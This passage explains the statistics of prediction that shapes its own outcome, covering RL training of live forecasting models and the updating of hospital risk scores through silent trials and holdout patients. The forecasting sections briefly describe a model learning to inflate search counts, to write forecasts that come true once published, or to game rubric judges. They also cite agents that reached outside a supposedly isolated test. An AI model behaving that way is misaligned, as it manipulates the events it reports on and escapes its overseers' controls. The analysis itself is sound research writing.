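the probability that the current model would write the response divided by the probability that the old model wrote it. If the old model gave a response half the time and the current one would give it a quarter of the time, its weight is 0.5. The weights in inverse propensity scoring work the same way. The system has to save the old probabilities when it generates the response, because the updated model no longer produces them.

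A response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the current model is 1% more likely to write each of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000, and if it is 1% less likely, the product is about 0.00004. A few trajectories can then dominate an update. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *BRACE* that this product drifts exponentially as trajectories get longer.

Developers therefore limit the weights, as Bottou and colleagues did with logged clicks. GRPO normally weights tokens separately and clips each token's ratio. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes scaling down a whole group of responses only when their average ratio exceeds a cap. The bias this introduces disappears as groups get larger, but FutureWorld's groups contain only four attempts.

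*COPC* (2026) explains that weighting each token correctly can still leave an error. Suppose the old model often searched for opinion polls but misread them, so those searches led to poor forecasts. The current model may read polls well. An importance ratio adjusts for how often each model would make the search, but the stored reward still reflects what the old model did next.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measured the effect of stale data while training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They limited how many updates old a response could be. The model learned more slowly at first when the limit was looser, and slowest when it was eight updates. They also divide a response's age into the updates that happen while the model is writing it and those that happen while the finished response waits for the trainer. When too many finished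 responses are waiting, their system discards some.

Discarding old forecasts cannot shorten the wait in FutureWorld, because the events still have to happen. Discarding the oldest forecasts would also remove the longest-range questions first. Li and colleagues warn of a similar bias in mathematics, where harder problems tend to need longer responses, which are older by the time they are finished. Their system therefore also checks how much the model's probabilities for the stored text have changed. A developer of a forecasting model could use the same check to keep old forecasts that the current model would still be likely to write.

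If the model were updated once a day, a forecast about an event 30 days away would be about 30 updates old when its reward arrived. Zhao and colleagues report stable training with data 50 updates old, and *COPC* reports gains with data 64 updates old. Neither result shows that training would work when rewards arrive weeks late.

The outcome can still be used after the stored forecasts are out of date. Once it is known, the developer can give the current model the stored search results, ask for new forecasts and score them immediately. This removes the mismatch between old and new forecasts, but the model no longer practises doing its own searches. Mantic's training run, which used fixed research, had the same limitation.

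### What FutureWorld withholds

The FutureWorld paper explains how the system stores forecasts but doesn't say who can read them before the events resolve, or whether anyone acts on them. The researchers chose live questions to prevent leaks and keep the training data current, and they don't discuss forecasts that influence their own outcomes. This omission hardly matters for their experiment, since a small model's forecast of the temperature in Dallas wouldn't change the temperature even if everyone read it. But a developer who trained a well-known model on questions about share prices would have to restrict who could read the stored forecasts, because they could move the prices.

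Besides forecasts, the model also produces search queries, which reach Google through a commercial search service before the outcome exists. Each model in training sends at least 2,000 a day. Most can't affect the answer to a question. But if a question were about how often a celebrity's name will be searched, and the count included automated searches, the model could raise the count by repeating its query. Training could then reward those searches, because the update treats them as the model's actions. An agent that could also post comments, fill in forms or place orders would have more ways to influence events. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a supposedly isolated test had reached outside systems, so developers have to check isolation instead of assuming it.

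FutureWorld's models can also read the odds on sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, which reflect the forecasts of other people and programs. The researchers allowed this because comparable systems do. This doesn't violate the condition that the model's answer must not affect the outcome, since odds published before the model answers are part of its input. But a model can improve by learning to find and copy them, which is why ForecastGym hides market prices. If another copy of the model traded on those markets, its forecasts would reach the model in training through the price, as with the two oracles that predict each other.

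### Live tests without training

Developers who only want to test a model can store live forecasts in the same way, and the forecasts don't become outdated because the model doesn't change. Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models, tested several models on 251 Polymarket questions on July 25, 2025, without showing them the market prices, and collected the outcomes a month later. It chose markets that were due to resolve within that month and had at least $1,000 in trading. It also required prices between 5% and 95%, because the outcomes of most open markets are already close to certain.

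Forecasting training lowered the Brier score of the company's own model from 0.253 to 0.199. The market scored 0.170, so training closed about 65% of the gap. Turtel and colleagues' 2025 test on resolved questions showed a reduction of about two-fifths, but it used different questions and a different starting model. The live comparison with the market is fairer because a leak in a backdated test can improve the models' forecasts but not the recorded market price.

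Other live tests run continuously. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes new questions from prediction markets and public databases and compares models with expert forecasters and the general public. Prophet Arena tests models on open Kalshi events. University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* quotes an OpenAI research head calling Prophet Arena "the only benchmark that can't be hacked". A model can't memorise an outcome that doesn't exist yet, but it might be able to influence one.

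### Scoring the reasoning without waiting

Echo, a forecasting system from the company UniPat AI, also trains on live questions but doesn't wait for the outcomes. A language model scores the reasoning behind each forecast against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the reasoning considers events that could trigger the outcome. According to Machine Heart's *Echo*, language models propose rubrics and revise them until the rubrics' ranking of forecasting models matches a ranking based on real outcomes as closely as possible. Each subject has its own rubric, and the one for politics has 20 criteria.

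Withholding a rollout prevents the answer from affecting the event. Scoring with a rubric leaves that effect possible but stops the event from affecting the reward for an individual forecast, so the model gains nothing in training by changing the event. The model can instead increase its reward by writing whatever the scoring model rates highly. Outcomes still affect rewards indirectly, because they determine which rubric the developer uses.

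The rubric may also fit the ranking by chance. Echo's leaderboard compares 12 models. If the rubric search uses the same 12, about one in twenty worthless rubrics would have a rank correlation above 0.5 with the true order, so a search through hundreds would find many that look useful. Echo's model leads the leaderboard with 1034.2 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 1032.2. On the usual Elo scale, a 2-point lead corresponds to winning 50.3% of comparisons.

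*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method in more detail. The agent searches for a while, writes down its current probability, evidence and remaining questions, then clears its search history and continues from those notes. A language model scores each stretch of work for the quality of its searches, evidence, inference, probabilities and notes. The reward is the average score, between 0 and 1, or −1 if the agent has made a serious error such as inventing a fact.

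Chai and colleagues argue that a judge's scores are less noisy than outcomes. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, an 80% forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 when it happens and 0.64 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.16. A perfect judge would give the forecast a score equivalent to 0.16 every time. They prove that such a judge would leave the average update unchanged and reduce the variance of the updates. But to do this for every forecast, the judge would need each event's true probability in advance.

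FutureWorld trained a 35-billion-parameter model and tested it on questions that resolved in August and September 2026. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Version of the model | Polymarket, 126 questions | ForecastBench, 229 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| After imitating examples with notes | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| Then trained with rubric rewards, using GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
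| Then trained with rubric rewards, using PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |

PPO is an older algorithm related to GRPO that uses a learned baseline. Most of the improvement on Polymarket came before the rubric rewards were added, while most of the improvement on ForecastBench came from those rewards. The human reference score on the Polymarket questions was 0.134, which was better than the score of any version of the model.

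In a separate check of 150 trajectories from 30 live questions, Chai and colleagues found that forecasts with detected reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as forecasts without them. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal poor reasoning. The result could also mean that some of the errors have little effect on accuracy, and 30 questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

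### If the forecasts were published or traded

UniPat AI (2026) publishes Echo's questions, probabilities and results so that others can check them. The company also let five agents trade in live markets and states that four had positive results. If each agent had an even chance of success, at least four of the five would succeed about 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill.

Echo's examples include forecasts that Nvidia would remain the world's most valuable company until the end of March and that the cryptocurrency ether would not reach a new high by then. Neither forecast was likely to influence the result. Nvidia's lead, for example, was about $700 billion. A trusted forecast about a small cryptocurrency could move its price much more easily. Even a trade that doesn't affect the event changes the odds that other forecasting agents read.

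If FutureWorld published its forecasts and kept training on the results, what the model learned would depend on how the update compared them. All four attempts at a question share one outcome. Let f₁ to f₄ be the forecasts, r₁ to r₄ their rewards, μ the average reward, and p the event's chance of happening. The expected advantage of forecast i, without dividing by the spread of the rewards, is

E(rᵢ − μ) = ¼ Σ (fⱼ − p)² − (fᵢ − p)².

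The event's uncertainty, p(1 − p), cancels out because it lowers all four rewards equally. An attempt therefore gains no advantage over the others just by making the event more predictable.

Suppose three of four attempts give 50% and the fourth gives 90%, the system publishes one at random, and the event then happens with the published probability. The 90% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.09 if it is published and 0.41 if another is, for an average of 0.33. The 50% forecasts score 0.25 either way, so training favours them. The training is still unsafe because the model can learn to make forecasts that come true only once published, like the 10.5 for the company that would otherwise earn 6.

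The protection also depends on how the advantage is calculated. The original version of GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which gives the 90% forecast in this example an average advantage of +0.35, so training reinforces it. A method that takes one forecast per question and compares its reward with a learned baseline would also reward the model for making events more predictable.

A developer can prove that a forecast was made before the event without revealing the forecast in advance. On the day of the forecast, the developer publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the forecast and a long random number. After recording the outcome, the developer releases the forecast and the number so that anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches. Without the random number, a reader could discover the forecast early by calculating the code for every percentage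 from 0 to 100.

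## Hospital risk scores: silent trials and holdout patients

Doctors need risk scores to decide whom to treat, so a hospital can't withhold every score until the outcome is known. But once doctors act on a score, the outcome no longer shows what would have happened without it. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of a heart attack, and the hospital gives them a drug that halves the risk. Only 20% of them then have heart attacks, so a model refitted on these results will give similar patients a 20% risk. If the hospital treats only patients above 30%, it will stop giving them the drug, and their risk will return to 40%.

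### What a refitted score measures

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this naive updating. Let X be what the hospital knows about a patient and Y the outcome. The first model, ρ₀, estimates E(Y | X), the average outcome given those facts. The refitted model estimates

E(Y | X, do(ρ₀)),

where do(ρ₀) means that someone calculated the first score and gave it to people who could act on it. The new score is right for patients whose doctors still see the old one, but the hospital uses it to replace the old one. Liley and colleagues compare this with flu vaccination. Flu looks less dangerous in a vaccinated population, which could wrongly suggest that people no longer need the vaccine.

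If the developer keeps refitting, each score depends on the one before:

new score = h(old score),

where h gives the patient's risk when doctors act on the old score. Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score leads to more treatment and that more treatment lowers the risk. There is then exactly one score that refitting would leave unchanged. If raising the score by one point near that value lowers the risk by a point or more, the scores normally end up switching between two values. If doctors respond weakly enough, the scores converge.

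The table shows patients whose risk is 40% without treatment at two hospitals. The first hospital gives full treatment for scores above 30% and none for scores below. The second gives full treatment at a score of 40% and proportionally less at lower scores, so its patients' risk is 40% minus half the score.

| | All-or-nothing treatment | Treatment in proportion to the score |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 40% |
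| First refit | 20% | 20% |
| Second refit | 40% | 30% |
| Third refit | 20% | 25% |
| Fourth refit | 40% | 27.5% |
| Long run | switches between 20% and 40% | 26.7% |

The second hospital's final score is accurate, because 26.7% of its patients have heart attacks. But the patients get only two-thirds of the full treatment, and their doctors can't tell from the score that the risk without treatment is 40%. Liley and colleagues show that even when scores converge, they don't generally lead to the best use of limited treatment. They also show that a better fitting method can appear to perform worse after doctors have acted on earlier scores, so a hospital might reject an improvement.

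One option is to keep using the old score and add the new one to it. Doctors would treat patients with an old score of 40% as before, then read their new score of 20% as the risk that remains. Liley and colleagues analyse this approach in a part of their preprint that was not peer reviewed. In a simplified version, repeatedly adding new scores brings all patients towards the same level of risk, however much treatment that takes. Under other plausible assumptions, the scores vary chaotically.

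### Accurate scores that harm patients

Doctors' responses to a risk score can also make its prediction come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. One predicts which patients will return soon after discharge, and extra follow-up care can prevent the return. The other predicts death, and a high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

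*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. To avoid burdening patients who have little time left, a medical centre decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

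The usual measure of how well such a model ranks patients is the area under the curve, or AUC. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. The following invented figures, with 100 patients in each group, show how the AUC can rise.

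| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model's AUC improves because the two groups now differ more. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it, and harmful if some group's outcomes get worse. In simulations, they found models that were both self-fulfilling and harmful, even without extreme treatment effects. The AUC could rise by more than 0.1.

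To tell whether a model helped, we need to know whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now, as well as the direction of the change. The next table gives the paper's results for a simple setting with one treatment and one yes-or-no fact about each patient.

| The model directs treatment to | Before the model, the hospital treated | If the AUC rises, the model | If the AUC falls, the model |
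|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harmed patients | Helped patients |
| High-risk patients | Everybody | Helped patients | Harmed patients |
| Patients likely to do well | Nobody | Helped patients | Harmed patients |
| Patients likely to do well | Everybody | Harmed patients | Helped patients |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the last row. A heart-attack score that prompts doctors to give high-risk patients a useful drug belongs in the first. The drug makes those patients' outcomes more like everyone else's, which lowers the AUC. A hospital that withdrew a score because its AUC had fallen could therefore be ending a policy that saved lives.

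Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, 40% of the patients it puts at 40% risk have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treated patients as they had before, or they changed treatment only for patients on whom the change had no effect.

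According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. If a hospital group ran several models at different sites and kept the one with the highest AUC, it could favour the model that harmed patients most. This selection would work like Krueger and colleagues' outer loop, even though no developer had trained the models to influence patients.

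### Running the model in silence

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on live patients but doesn't show the results to the people treating them. Patients receive their usual care, and if the hospital wasn't yet using the model, they lose nothing by having its results withheld. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists other names for the design, including shadow trial and silent evaluation.

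*The silent trial* describes a silent trial of a model that detects obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by blocked urine flow, from ultrasound images. The researchers counted a patient as having the condition if the patient had surgery. They acknowledge that this depends partly on patients' preferences, surgeons' judgement and changing guidelines. This definition makes it especially important to hide the scores from surgeons, because a surgeon who saw a high score might operate when they otherwise wouldn't have, and the operation itself would make the prediction correct.

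The researchers also treated repeat ultrasounds of the same patient as independent samples. They note that this discards information about how a kidney changes over time. Treating the scans as independent can also make the results look more precise than they are, because ten scans of one patient provide less evidence than one scan each of ten patients.

A silent trial needs enough patients to produce a useful number of events. If a complication affects 2.7% of patients, a trial with 1,000 patients will have about 27 cases, and the 95% interval for the overall rate will be about 1.7% to 3.7%. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that is correlated with the outcome of interest. For example, a hospital could check a blood test after a week instead of waiting a year to count deaths. However, a model that predicts the blood test well may predict deaths less well.

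A review led by Adelaide University researchers found wide variation in the methods and measures used in silent trials, and no formal guidelines, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials used technical measures that weren't clinically useful, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. McCradden, one of the reviewers, wants hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting an AI tool. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how researchers evaluate medical AI after building it, also describes inconsistent terms and varied study designs.

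Even a well-run silent trial measures the model's accuracy only while nobody acts on its scores. Of 1,000 patients at 40% risk, about 400 will have heart attacks during the trial. Once doctors see the scores and prescribe the drug, about 200 out of 1,000 such patients will. The count alone doesn't show whether the drug prevented the other 200 heart attacks or the model became less accurate.

The mix of patients can change too. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a triage system that alters when and how patients arrive, while the link between symptoms and illnesses stays the same. A silent trial can't show either change in advance.

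Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial to find out whether the live model helps. Doctors or clinics are randomly assigned to work with or without the model, and the difference in their patients' outcomes measures its effect. Comparing one hospital before and after deployment is less reliable, because other policies and treatments may have changed at the same time.

### How many patients to hold out

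A silent trial ends when the model goes live, and from then on new data reflect doctors' responses to it. A holdout design continues the trial for a randomly chosen group of patients. The hospital never gives their doctors a score, and the developer refits the model on those patients alone, because it needs data on patients whose care the score didn't influence. The counterfactual oracle design also withholds a random share of answers, but it does so to remove an incentive to manipulate.

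Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a random holdout group, as Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. Doctors usually have a reason for leaving these patients untreated, and that reason may also affect their risk.

If no patient at 40% risk would get the drug without a score, each one whose score is withheld loses a treatment that would have lowered their risk by 20 percentage points.

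| Patients held out | Extra heart attacks | Standard error of the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 points |

Precision grows only with the square root of the number of holdout patients, so halving the standard error requires four times as many of them. Harm grows in proportion to their number, so there would also be four times as many extra heart attacks. A real model also has to estimate risk for many kinds of patient.

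Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues look for the number of holdout patients, n, that minimises the total cost:

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

N is the number of patients held out plus the number who will receive scores from the refitted model. The average cost is k₁ for a patient without a score and k₂(n) for a patient scored by a model trained on n others. Cost can be measured in deaths, cases of a disease or money.

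They prove that a single best size for the holdout set exists under four assumptions. First, the average outcome for unscored patients must not depend on how many there are. Second, more training data must make the score more useful. Third, each added patient must improve it less than the one before. Fourth, a model trained on very few patients must lead to worse care than no model, and one trained on enough patients to better care.

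The formula becomes simple if k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the cost per patient with unlimited training data and a measures how much a small sample hurts. Setting the slope of ℓ(n) to zero then gives

n = √(aN / (k₁ − c)).

A health service with four times as many patients therefore needs a holdout group only twice as large, which halves each patient's chance of being in it.

### The pre-eclampsia example

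Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their method to ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors don't give it to everyone. The researchers imagine a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a model refitted every five years, which makes N about 400,000. They assume that the 10% of women assessed as being at highest risk get aspirin, whether doctors use ASPRE or existing guidelines.

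From published data, the researchers estimate that the guidelines would place 20% of future cases in that top tenth. About 5.4% of the women in that group would develop pre-eclampsia without aspirin, compared with 2.4% of the others. The researchers did not have the original ASPRE data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how the score would improve with more training patients.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best holdout size in two ways. The first assumes that the expected number of cases per scored patient follows a power law as the holdout group grows, and gives 10,271 women, with a 90% interval of 8,103 to 12,438. The second starts from the same curve but lets the data depart from it, and gives 13,313. These are 2.6% and 3.3% of all the women. The expected totals over five years are 8,172 and 8,164 cases, so the choice between the two sizes hardly matters. The researchers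 advise erring towards a larger group, because the number of cases can rise much faster when the group is too small.

The case counts are less reliable than the method. The paper gives k₁ as both 2.35% and 2.2%. Its formula also multiplies the treated women's risk by 0.37, the share of risk that aspirin removes, when it should use 0.63, the share that remains. With the printed figures, a holdout group of 10,271 would have about 17 to 32 more cases than if those women had received scores. The whole population would have about 630 to 1,230 fewer cases than if nobody received a score.

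In a more general result, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare how each strategy's extra cost, relative to a score that always equals the true risk, grows with the population. If the true risks keep changing over time, the extra cost of never updating, or of refitting on treated patients, grows at least in proportion to the population. With holdout patients and suitably frequent updates, it can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the population size, so a population eight times as large would have only about four times the extra cost. The proof assumes, among other things, that the cost per patient rises in proportion to the score's squared error, though the researchers show that they can relax this assumption.

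### Whether withholding is fair

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that holdout groups look ethically doubtful. They argue that every alternative leaves the whole population with worse scores, while a holdout group limits the harm to a few people. They make an exception when leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable, which amounts to making k₁ infinite. Holding patients out is easier to justify for less serious conditions, such as tooth decay.

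Minimising total harm doesn't settle the question, though, because a holdout puts some patients at risk to benefit others. The hospital holds patients out near the end of one period and uses the better model in the next. If a patient in the holdout group has a preventable heart attack, the improved score comes too late for them, though it may help another patient a year later.

It also matters how much being held out raises each patient's risk. In the heart-attack example, it adds 200 events per 1,000 patients, which few hospitals could defend, while in the pre-eclampsia example it adds roughly two or three per 1,000.

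Withholding risk scores for some patients is easiest to justify when a model is new and nobody knows whether it helps. The held-out patients may lose nothing, and as Liley and colleagues note, a randomly chosen group works like the control arm of a clinical trial. If the scored patients do much better, the hospital learns that the model is worth using, but leaving anyone out becomes harder to justify.

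### When doctors learn from scored patients

A doctor who sees hundreds of scores may learn which kinds of patients the model rates as high-risk and start treating similar patients who have no score. This helps the holdout patients, but it means the model has indirectly affected their outcomes. Suppose a group of holdout patients has a 40% risk without treatment, and a drug halves that risk. If doctors recognise and treat half of the group, its recorded risk falls to 30%. A hospital that relies on this figure and treats only patients above 30% would then stop treating anyone in this risk group.

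Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues think this is not a serious problem if the doctors' new habits last, because 30% is then the true risk under ordinary care without a score. If doctors lose those habits, for example because they come to rely on the scores, 30% is too low.

A hospital can prevent this by assigning whole clinics to the holdout group, so that no doctor treats both kinds of patient. But patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other, which makes the estimate less precise. With m patients per clinic and a correlation of r between outcomes within a clinic, the variance increases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For 1,000 patients in 20 clinics and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. The standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.9 points, so the 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 290 chosen individually.

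### Predicting the risk under each treatment

A model can also estimate two risks for the same patient, such as 40% without the drug and 20% with it. The doctor's choice of treatment then doesn't make either estimate wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this approach, called prediction under intervention, when the aim is to improve treatment decisions.

Boeken and colleagues show when a conditional forecast stays correct even when people react to it. In their Covid-19 example, any single forecast of case numbers was wrong because the government reacted to it. A pair of forecasts, many cases without social distancing and few with it, stays correct whichever policy the government chooses. They prove that a forecaster who knows only which variables affect which can be sure a correct forecast exists only if the forecast's conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome.

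A hospital risk score can affect a patient's outcome in several ways. A high score may lead to a prescription, to an extra check-up, or to a frightened patient giving up smoking. A forecast conditional only on the prescription would still change the outcome through the other two.

Scoring is also difficult because we see each patient's outcome under only one treatment. Suppose a patient has a 30% risk of dying with surgery and a 90% risk without it. If a forecaster reports both risks honestly, the surgeon will operate, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it instead reports a 95% risk with surgery, the surgeon won't operate, so nobody can check that false forecast. Only the honest 90% forecast is scored, and its expected score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is lower and therefore better.

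Boeken and colleagues propose two remedies. One rewards the forecaster partly for how well things turn out for the decision maker and adds a suitably scaled proper score. The forecaster in the example would then lose reward by steering the patient away from surgery.

The other remedy is to use a score that estimates only the forecast's error and leaves out the event's uncertainty. For example, if two patients have the same risk p and independent outcomes y₁ and y₂, then for a forecast f, (f − y₁)(f − y₂) averages (f − p)², whatever p is. This score removes the gain from the false forecast about surgery, but it adds no loss, because the surgeon never tests that forecast.

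Training a model on old records or in a silent trial creates no such incentive, since the doctors chose treatments without seeing its forecasts. But the developer still has to separate the treatment's effect from the doctors' reasons for choosing it, as with the kidney-stone patients. If doctors mostly give the heart drug to patients who look less healthy, and the records don't show how healthy each patient looked, a model trained on those records will underestimate how well the drug works.

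To avoid this, the hospital must record which treatment each patient received and everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of receiving each treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that most hospitals can meet these requirements, because doctors' decisions are subtle and records often omit how doctors responded to a score. *AI as an intervention* recommends using existing records in this way alongside silent trials. But if every high-risk patient gets the drug, measuring their risk without the drug means withholding it from some of them, which is harder to justify than withholding a score.

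When trials have measured the treatment's effect, a developer can use treated patients' outcomes to estimate their risk without treatment. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia to about 63% of its untreated level, with a standard error of 9 percentage points. If 3.4% of treated women develop the condition, their estimated risk without aspirin is 3.4% / 0.63 = 5.4%. Even if the 3.4% is exact, allowing two standard errors either way for aspirin's effect gives a range of 4.2% to 7.6%. The calculation assumes that aspirin works as well for these women as it did in the trials, and that the hospital knows which of them actually took it.
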